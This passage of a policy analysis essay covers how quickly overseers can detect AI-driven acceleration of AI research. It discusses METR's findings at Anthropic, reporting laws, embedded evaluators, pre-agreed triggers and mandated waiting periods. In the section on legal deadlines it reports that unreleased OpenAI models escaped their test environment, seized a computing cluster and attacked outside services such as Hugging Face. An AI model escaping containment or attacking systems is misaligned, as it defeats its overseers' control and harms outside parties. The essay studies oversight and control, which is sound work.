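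Using the "fastest sustained rate" as the baseline could give a lower factor, because METR compared the current pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate was 17 points a year instead of 15, the present 29 points is only 1.7 times as fast. On the other hand, AI was already writing some of Anthropic's code in 2025. If that sped up research, the rate without AI was lower and the true factor is higher. Cotra's conclusion is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, but the benchmark data alone can't establish it.

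### Where the 13 months went

Scores began to rise faster around October 2025, and METR published its finding about 13 months later. The review of the July models took about 16 weeks.

| Stage | Change of pace since October 2025 | Models of July 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Before METR began work | 10 months | 4 weeks |
| METR's investigation | 11 weeks | 11 weeks |
| From the end of the work to publication | 1 week | 1 week |
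| Total | 13 months | 16 weeks |

Publication came quickly after the investigation ended, but Anthropic and METR probably settled many of the redactions while it was under way, so some of the eleven weeks may have been spent preparing for publication.

Most of the first ten months was probably spent waiting for data. On the previous section's assumptions, confirming a speed-up of 1.9 takes about nine months with a new model every two months, so confirmation would have come around July 2026. An evaluator who had been at Anthropic all along might have published then, four months before METR did, but the evidence would have been weaker. METR's case for a lasting change relied partly on the newest internal models, which made a one-time jump less plausible.

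Anthropic's private report contained nearly the same estimate in August, more than ten months after the change and 12 weeks before outsiders learned of it. Publishing the estimate in August would have shortened the detection delay by those 12 weeks, but most of the delay had already occurred.

Anthropic also gave rough estimates in the system cards for its new models. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of about 1.7 from one card and at least 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. A reader of these cards would have had an early hint, though not from an independent source.

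Outside evaluations can be much faster when they address a narrower question. On September 1, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI R&D. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. An assessment like this can show what one model can do, but not how fast the company is progressing.

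Full reviews have been consistently slow. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February risk report on May 8, about three months after the report. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion without the evidence that had accumulated since the release of Opus 4.6, so the delay made this review more reliable.

In the 13 months before publication, Anthropic made progress that would have taken about 25 months at its former pace. The company's models were therefore already about a year ahead of where that pace would have put them when the public learned of the acceleration.

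The 13-month figure is uncertain because it depends on when the acceleration began. dprkay thinks progress was at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old rate. If the larger change came with Mythos Preview in April, the delay was closer to seven months.

### Explanations that don't require feedback

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation of METR's result. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents with that acceleration, because the agents weren't good enough yet. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models didn't roughly double until late 2025. Anthropic may simply have gotten the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

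Anthropic and OpenAI each seem to have doubled their pace of improvement once. If AI had sped up research on top of the gain from reasoning models, one might expect the leading models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Anthropic was improving somewhat faster than OpenAI both before and after the two companies sped up, so it has caught up and taken the lead. Epoch AI's public index shows this pattern without any of Anthropic's internal data.

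METR's findings don't completely rule out this explanation. A company can start using reinforcement learning much more effectively without increasing its total training compute any faster, and METR thinks factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. But the explanation fits late 2026 less well. A delayed gain from reinforcement learning should produce one change of slope, followed by a straight line or a slowdown. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, which is consistent with progress still speeding up, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Several more models at the same slope would favor nostalgebraist's account, while a steeper slope would favor METR's.

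dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph to see which other patterns would fit. One is a sudden jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier slope. If the new slope begins ten weeks after staff first had an early version of Mythos Preview, to give them time to learn to use it, the factor is 1.69. METR's data count against a jump with no lasting acceleration, but they fit a jump combined with a smaller acceleration quite well. The distinction is important for forecasts, because a jump doesn't keep adding to the rate of progress.

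The index may also make progress look more regular than it is, because researchers design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do. dprkay suggests that the apparent change may be only noise that happens to match people's expectations. That seems unlikely given METR's confidence interval, but it isn't absurd, since some assumptions give an estimate of 1.1.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's October report found no significant end-to-end acceleration, although AI was writing most of the company's production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

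A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, but a steady index doesn't prove that AI contributes nothing. If further progress is getting harder, AI's help may be keeping the pace steady. A mild speed-up could also go unnoticed, since confirming a 1.3-fold speed-up takes about 19 months if a new model comes out every two months.

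### The dispute over compounding and secrecy

Cotra and Mowshowitz are more worried about what comes next than about the present speed. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He notes that the measured pace is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's automation figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year.

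These forecasts assume that the speed-up compounds, so that a rise from 1 to 1.9 in one year is followed by a rise to 3.6 the next. Two straight lines with different slopes can't show whether it will compound. METR's finding that no bottleneck would clearly prevent further acceleration makes compounding more credible, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

The result surprised some people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz himself had expected roughly what METR found. He argues that people inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up, and that outsiders should have given this more weight. The October report from Google DeepMind is a reason for caution, since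 insiders at different companies were not all saying the same thing.

Critics of the redactions object that the public has to trust METR on the most important conclusions. Brinsa argues that once a model helps build its successor, any oversight must happen between an internal advance and its disclosure. METR itself wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions make them harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious argument, because publishing a method that speeds up research could cause the acceleration that overseers want to prevent. But it is a stronger reason to withhold methods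 than numbers, since an estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving would help outsiders a great deal and need not reveal how Anthropic achieved the improvement.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant despite the redactions, but asks what a meaningful independent evaluation would require. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes a company's redactions, which gives an evaluator a reason to soften its criticism even if it takes no money from the company.

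Mowshowitz criticizes the redactions but would rather have a redacted report than none. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he admits he was wrong to be skeptical of the company's periodic reports, because Anthropic disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have kept to itself. He still thinks Congress should see METR's full report, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then examine the evidence without Anthropic having to reveal it to competitors.

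## How quickly findings are reported and acted on

Confirming an acceleration doesn't slow it. Someone still has to tell the people who can act, and those people have to decide what to do and then do it. Most reporting deadlines in AI law start with an incident, such as a theft or an injury, but research can speed up for months without one.

### Legal deadlines

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, gives AI developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

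- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

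A catastrophic risk is a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

A doubling of research speed fits none of these definitions, and some serious accidents may not either. According to the Institute for Progress, in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. If nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, California's definition would cover the incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

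SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An acceleration that causes no incident could appear in these summaries only if the company treats it as a catastrophic risk. One that began just after a summary might go unreported for three months. If the doubling time is 3.6 months and the margin is two doublings, those three months are 42% of the 7.2 months allowed.

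The summaries are confidential, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. SB 53 expressly lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. Whistleblowing may therefore be the fastest legal route. Employees covered by the law can go to the state attorney general or a federal authority at any time if they have reasonable cause to believe their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But this route works only if an employee sees the evidence, understands it and is willing to come forward.

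New York's RAISE Act, which will take effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer can therefore investigate for three weeks before making that determination and still meet the deadline.

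The shorter deadline doesn't help with an acceleration, because New York shares California's definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. However, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's financial regulator has broad power to write rules under the act. It might use that power to ask for more. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

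The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They also agree to update their risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The capabilities they must consider include automating AI research, so the code comes closer to covering acceleration than the American laws do. But the reports cover models on the European market, and a company may use a model internally for months before selling it.

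| Rule | Deadline | Does an acceleration without an incident trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| California: incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to people | No |
| California: summary of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Only if the company's assessment covers it |
| New York: incident report, from January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
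| EU code: incident report | 2 to 15 days | No |
| EU code: updated risk report | At least every six months for the most capable models | Only if it affects the risk from a model on the market |

Some people in California want to close this gap. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) concludes that the state still needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and to prepare for recursive self-improvement. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the governor asked state agencies for recommendations, due on November 16, on embedded auditors, kill switches and wider incident reporting.

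### What companies do when they cross their own thresholds

Companies' voluntary rules cover acceleration more directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated AI R&D, which the company reaches if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation. Under the policy's third version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

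On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases this conclusion on the company's general pace and its expectations for later models, not on what it has observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress.

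But crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. The policy lists what the company plans to do at that level:

- run ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers
- log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems
- assess its models systematically for dangerous tendencies
- improve its internal testing of safeguards
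- publish the results in Risk Reports, with at least one outside review.

Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2, long before November. GovAI notes that the company describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "no hard commitments". The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as making a strong argument that even the best-funded attackers could not use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic won't commit to following these recommendations alone, because it expects that less careful companies would then set the pace.

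The central logs could still help with the next acceleration. A company that records all its development work in one place can see within days how much of that work AI is doing, without organizing a survey or waiting for a new model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) makes a stronger written commitment. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of self-improvement, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. As noted earlier, though, AI could advance about three generations before anyone confirms that it meets the speed criterion for that level. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) responds to faster AI research mainly with stronger security and a safety review before large-scale internal use. Both companies mostly schedule assessments around new models rather than fixed dates, so an acceleration between models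 may not prompt an assessment.

Anthropic has also acted outside its policy. On November 30 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The delay is set for six weeks, but the company could extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

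A later release gives society more time to prepare, but it doesn't by itself stop the company's researchers from using the model to build the next one. Outsiders who rely on public models also get their evidence six weeks later. Anthropic may do more to address research speed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development.

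### Evaluators inside companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with roughly the same access as an employee but reports independently. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk directly to staff. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity.

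In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

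When progress accelerates, the main advantage of having a team already inside the company is that it can start investigating earlier. METR began its investigation about ten months after Anthropic's progress sped up. A team already there could have followed the evidence as it came in, and would have known of the company's estimate in August instead of when it finished its own work. It still would have had to wait for enough measurements to confirm the new trend.

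Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason to start early. Outside testers used to see only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The attack on Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so those tests couldn't have caught it. They would also miss the start of any acceleration, since a model can speed up research as soon as staff begin using it.

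An evaluator who learns of a problem sooner may not report it sooner. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. To shorten the response time, evaluators would need a reporting deadline, a recipient with the power to act, and permission to report a number such as "1.9 times" even if the details stay secret.

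### Channels between governments

The US government set up several arrangements in 2026, but none clearly covers acceleration. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme* (Desmarais, 2026) lists the risks CAISI tests for as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The White House also has a voluntary framework for vetting models before release, but doesn't plan to publish it, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

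In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House is considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, the required audits could cover research speed.

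In September, the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline can cut the time a message takes from days to minutes. But the two governments would first have to agree that a speedup in research warrants a call, and each would have to learn of the speedup from its own companies. The Institute for Progress recommends that the two governments use their existing dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways to verify each other's activities.

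### Dividing the time allowed

The delay condition sets the total time overseers have, but not when each step must happen within it. With an assumed margin of two doublings, they have 24 months from the first detectable sign if the doubling time is 12 months, 7.2 months if it is 3.6 months, and two months if it is one month.

Confirmation is the hardest stage to fit into the time available. In the earlier formula, the time needed to confirm a change in slope is proportional to δ^(−2/3), where δ is the size of the change. If growth is twice as fast both before and after the change, δ doubles and confirmation takes 37% less time. But the time available falls by 50%, so confirmation takes a larger share of it as growth gets faster.

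The next table is based on the earlier estimate that confirming a 1.9-fold speed-up takes nine months with a new model every two months. It uses that estimate for the 3.6-month doubling time, which is also a speed-up of about 1.9-fold from the previous doubling time of seven months, and scales it for the other two doubling times. The last column assumes half as much random error in each measurement.

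| Doubling time | Total time allowed (months) | Confirmation with a model every two months | With weekly measurements | Weekly, with half the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 | 21 months | 10 months | 6.3 months |
| 3.6 months | 7.2 | 9 months | 4.5 months | 2.8 months |
| 1 month | 2 | 4 months | 1.9 months | 1.2 months |

Overseers who wait for finished models can confirm the acceleration in time only in the slowest case, which leaves them three months for everything else. In the other two cases, they need weekly measurements from inside the companies. These confirmation times give only a 50% chance of confirming the acceleration, and a 90% chance takes about 40% longer.

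The schedule below is one way to divide the time. It assumes weekly measurements with half the error and gives any leftover time to the stages that involve the most people.

| Stage | 12-month doubling time | 3.6-month doubling time | 1-month doubling time | Observed in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | 13 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 days | 3 to 8 weeks for published figures on daily work |
| Confirming | 52 weeks | 14 weeks | 37 days | About 10 months at Anthropic, including measurement |
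| Reporting | 4 weeks | 1 week | 1 day | 12 weeks from Anthropic's private estimate to METR's report |
| Deciding | 22 weeks | 6 weeks | 1 day | 5 days to declare the threshold met, 25 days to delay a release |
| Acting | 13 weeks | 8 weeks | 20 days | No measured slowdown by early December |
| Total | 104 weeks | 31 weeks | 61 days | About 14 months so far |

With a 12-month doubling time, the institutions of 2026 might be fast enough. They would have used 14 of the 24 months, leaving ten, which is a reasonable time to agree on a response and carry it out.

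At 3.6 months, they are already too late by this standard. Measuring and confirming would have to take about 16 weeks instead of ten months, and reporting one week instead of 12. Both are possible in principle, since companies can read their own records every week and an embedded evaluator could report an estimate within days of agreeing with it. The company's own decisions were fast enough, although none of them has measurably slowed research.

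At one month, every stage has to be shorter, and the schedule has no spare time. Raising the chance of confirmation to 90% would take about 51 days, leaving ten days for everything else. People would have one day to make a decision they had never faced before, so in practice they would have to make it beforehand.

New legislation takes too long for the two faster schedules, so officials facing a fast acceleration can use only the powers they already have. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a legislator proposed SB 53 on January 7, 2025, and the governor signed it almost nine months later. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year after the governor signed it. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, so anything faster needs a two-thirds vote, a budget bill, an executive order or emergency powers.

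Some delays in acting are also hard to remove. A company can stop its own training runs within hours, but several companies need time to check that the others have stopped too. Improvements that researchers have already found may keep speeding up their work. If an improvement normally takes three months to reach daily use, research could keep accelerating for up to three months after training stops. With a one-month doubling time, this delay alone exceeds the time allowed. The response would therefore have to stop researchers from adopting new models and methods, as well as stop the training of new models.

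### Assessments triggered by growth

A fixed interval between assessments gets less useful as growth speeds up. If a company assesses its models every three months, the monitored quantity grows by 19% between assessments if it doubles every 12 months, by 78% if it doubles every 3.6 months, and eightfold if it doubles every month. The 7-1-7 target for outbreaks has the same weakness, since it allows 15 days for any disease, however fast it spreads.

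Overseers could instead require an assessment whenever the quantity has grown by a set amount. If that amount is half a doubling, or 41% growth, assessments come every six months at the slowest of the three rates, every eight weeks at the middle one and every 15 days at the fastest. The growth between assessments then uses up a quarter of a two-doubling margin at any of these rates. Overseers don't have to predict the growth rate or rewrite the rule when the rate changes.

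AI companies have used such rules before. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, and at least every three months. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase and every three months of further training. A fourfold increase is two doublings of effective compute, so if the margin were also two doublings, the first evaluation might come just as the margin ran out.

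The trigger has to be easy to measure often, because it determines when to run a more demanding test. The computing power that a company uses for AI labor would be suitable, since staff can check it daily. It can also rise for harmless reasons, but then the company only runs one unnecessary test. Missing a necessary test is more dangerous. This can happen if the trigger depends on a benchmark that is close to saturation, because the score barely rises and the assessments stop just when progress may be fastest. Setting a maximum interval between assessments, such as three months, protects against this.

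Each assessment also has to finish before the next one is due. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, longer than the eight weeks between assessments at the current doubling time. Its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 took 10 business days, which would just fit into a 15-day interval. A workable system would probably run a brief standard test at each trigger and start a full investigation only if the result looked unusual.

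### Responses agreed in advance

Deciding takes time partly because people have to settle several questions at once: whether the evidence is good enough, what to do, who has to do it and for how long. They can settle most of these in advance, so that they only have to confirm that the agreed condition has been met before acting.

Suppose several companies agree in January that if embedded evaluators find research moving at more than 1.5 times an agreed baseline, each company will stop giving new models to its research teams for two weeks. In April the evaluators report 1.7 times the baseline. The companies stop the next day, and everyone uses the two weeks to check the result and decide whether to go on. In the schedule for a 3.6-month doubling time, agreeing in advance saves nearly all of the six weeks allotted to deciding, which is a little over a third of a doubling.

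The Institute for Progress suggests a similar approach to "pacing", the idea that governments should be able to limit the speed of automated AI R&D. It proposes specifying in advance which research activities pose severe risks, with a threshold for each. If a company crosses a threshold, policymakers would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. The institute argues that concrete thresholds could also help people who disagree about the future compromise. Someone who thinks a large acceleration is impossible gives up little by agreeing to a rule they expect never to apply.

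Sarma and colleagues also recommend contingency plans with explicit triggers, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own. AI systems may soon be able to do this. If two weeks of full-time work is 80 hours, a time horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would reach that length in less than six months. Reliable success would come later, but planners who want to use this trigger should agree soon on how they will respond to it.

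The agreement also has to specify who measures the quantity, what baseline they use, who has the burden of proof and who can end the response. Giving one evaluator final authority for a limited time could prevent a dispute like the one over Anthropic's threshold.

### The risk of acting on a false alarm

An automatic response will sometimes halt useful work because of a fluke in the data. The risk is greatest when growth is fast, because overseers have to accept weaker evidence. With a one-month doubling time, lowering the standard of proof from two standard errors to 1.25 shortens confirmation from 37 days to 27, but it raises the chance of a false alarm on a single test from about 2% to 11%.

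How much this matters depends on the response the alarm triggers. With the most sensitive threshold in the earlier CUSUM example, three-month pauses would take up about 12% of all research time. If each alarm instead stopped only the adoption of new models for two weeks, about 2% would be affected. The most sensitive threshold raises the alarm four months sooner than the one that gives a false alarm every 20 years. At a 3.6-month doubling time, four months is 1.1 doublings, more than half of the assumed margin.

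The automatic part of the response should therefore be short, easy to reverse, and set to expire unless further evidence supports the alarm. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and for the rest of the day only if it falls by 20%. Anthropic's policy similarly suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might trigger less demanding versions of its safeguards.

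People can disagree about whether even short halts are worthwhile. If only one alarm in ten is real, companies accept nine unnecessary two-week halts, or 18 weeks in total, for each real acceleration they catch early. Those halts are justified if a runaway would be catastrophic, but not if it would stop by itself. A company would also lose ground to any competitor that hadn't signed the agreement, and might be tempted to measure less carefully to avoid setting off the alarm. Independent measurement reduces that temptation, but the company would still lose ground unless the other leading companies accept the same rule.

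## Slowing the loop with waiting periods, reviews and pauses

If overseers can't detect an acceleration quickly enough, they can try to slow the growth until their existing methods are fast enough. Social distancing has this effect in an epidemic. It doesn't make laboratories report faster, but if cases double every ten days instead of every four, they grow 2.6-fold during a two-week reporting delay instead of 11-fold. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) makes the same comparison and describes slower AI development as "flattening the curve".

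Under the delay condition, slowing progress would give overseers more time to detect a speed-up and respond. With a margin of two doublings and a doubling time of 3.6 months, they have 7.2 months, but the public learned of the speed-up at Anthropic only after about 13. If progress were half as fast, the same margin would last 14.4 months, leaving about six weeks to respond even if detection took 13 months.

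### What each measure changes in the loop

In Burtsev's model, the recursive reproduction number R rises with the share of each gain that survives development. When R is above 1 and research is very fast, a lead over the trend grows at the rate ln R / τ, where τ is the feedback delay. The measures proposed in 2026 act on different parts of this model.

| Measure | What it changes | Effect on R |
|---|---|---|
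| Waiting period before a new model joins research | Lengthens the feedback delay | None |
| Review before researchers adopt AI-made changes | Lowers the surviving share, and usually lengthens the delay | Lowers it |
| Limit on computing power for research | Lowers the baseline rate of progress | None in the basic model |
| Pause | Stops research for a time | None |

Suppose R is 1.5 and the feedback delay is half a year. The limiting growth rate is then ln 1.5 / 0.5, or 0.81 per year, and a lead doubles every 10.3 months. A 60-day waiting period raises the delay to 0.66 years, which lowers the growth rate to 0.61 per year and lengthens the doubling time to 13.6 months. A 90-day waiting period lowers the rate to 0.54 per year and lengthens the doubling time to 15.3 months. For any R above 1, the 60-day period slows growth by 25% and the 90-day period by 33%.

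The same waiting period has a larger effect on a faster loop. The next table shows the reduction in the limiting growth rate.

| Feedback delay before the measure | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| 3 months | 13% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 month | 32% | 66% | 75% |

A 60-day waiting period would make each trip around the loop take at least that long, even if AI shortened all the other steps to almost nothing. This minimum is probably the best argument for a waiting period, since overseers have the least chance of catching the fastest loops.

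A waiting period does much less while research is slow. At the start of Burtsev's transient takeoff scenario, R is already 1.5 but a lead grows by only about 4% a year. Waiting an extra sixty days would reduce that growth rate by about 2%, whereas halving the speed of research would nearly halve it. When research is very fast, halving its speed makes little difference and the feedback delay matters most. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reach a similar conclusion in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026). They would ideally combine a compute cap with a deployment lag, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag has more of its effect in the long term.

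Only review can bring R below 1 in the basic model, much as isolating patients can stop an outbreak if it prevents enough transmission. In the same scenario, R is 1.5 when half of each gain survives. If stricter review reduces the surviving share to 40%, R falls to 1.2 and the limiting growth rate falls by 55%, more than it does with a 90-day wait. If less than a third survives, the extra progress fades. However, a review that removes only faulty changes might not slow research, since those changes wouldn't have helped. It could speed research up by catching a bug before it ruins a training run.

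### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's 14 days

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a legal waiting period. Häggström (2026) quotes the terms in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. A company that trains a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could increase it substantially.

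Amodei considers it unremarkable that companies use AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, as they have for years. At the other extreme, models might one day build their successors without any human intervention or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow. With a waiting period, regulators don't have to decide which research tasks are too automated, but they still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable.

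The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei suggests for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a broader rule on pacing the frontier. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the pacing rule would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. The framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

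Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait on its own, as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research that aims to make future models more capable. Its safety and security teams can use the model immediately, according to Parekh. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

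Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and the company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and Parekh reports that more than 100 others are following. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

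### How much time a waiting period buys

The available estimates of delay are modest, and all come from one model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) used the model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate how far each measure would push back two milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026) used it in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

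| Measure | Full automation of AI R&D | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. The six-week delay in pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities far less, by two or three days, because other research continues during it.

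A waiting period adds little delay because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If a company finishes a better model every two months and waits 60 days, its researchers are always one model behind. The result is roughly what the feedback model would suggest, since a 25% lower growth rate adds four months to a year of acceleration. But the two models differ so much that the agreement may be a coincidence.

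Häggström, a mathematician, considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. He calculates that if Anthropic can no longer stop its models after six more generations, the waits add up to 84 days. He deliberately assumes that all progress stops during each wait. Gould and Bostock estimate 37 days because they allow for research that continues during the waits, so the actual delay may be less than half his figure.

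In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would provide about a third of one year.

A waiting period also gives people time to examine each model before it joins the loop. This matters most if a single model could cross the whole margin. An assessment as brief as METR's of Claude Mythos 5.1 would just fit into a 14-day wait. One as long as METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic would fit into 90 days but not 60. The extra time is useful only if someone can extend the wait when the results are bad.

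### The nine-month lag and other designs

Lifland and his co-authors had proposed a much longer delay in August, in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a list of ideas that the group produced in less than a week and describes as unpolished. Their proposal would allow companies to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. If this added nine months to a feedback delay of six months, the limiting growth rate would fall by 60%, and a lead that doubled every 10 months would instead take about 26 months to double. The rule would also cover every model, so nobody would have to judge whether a new one was significantly better.

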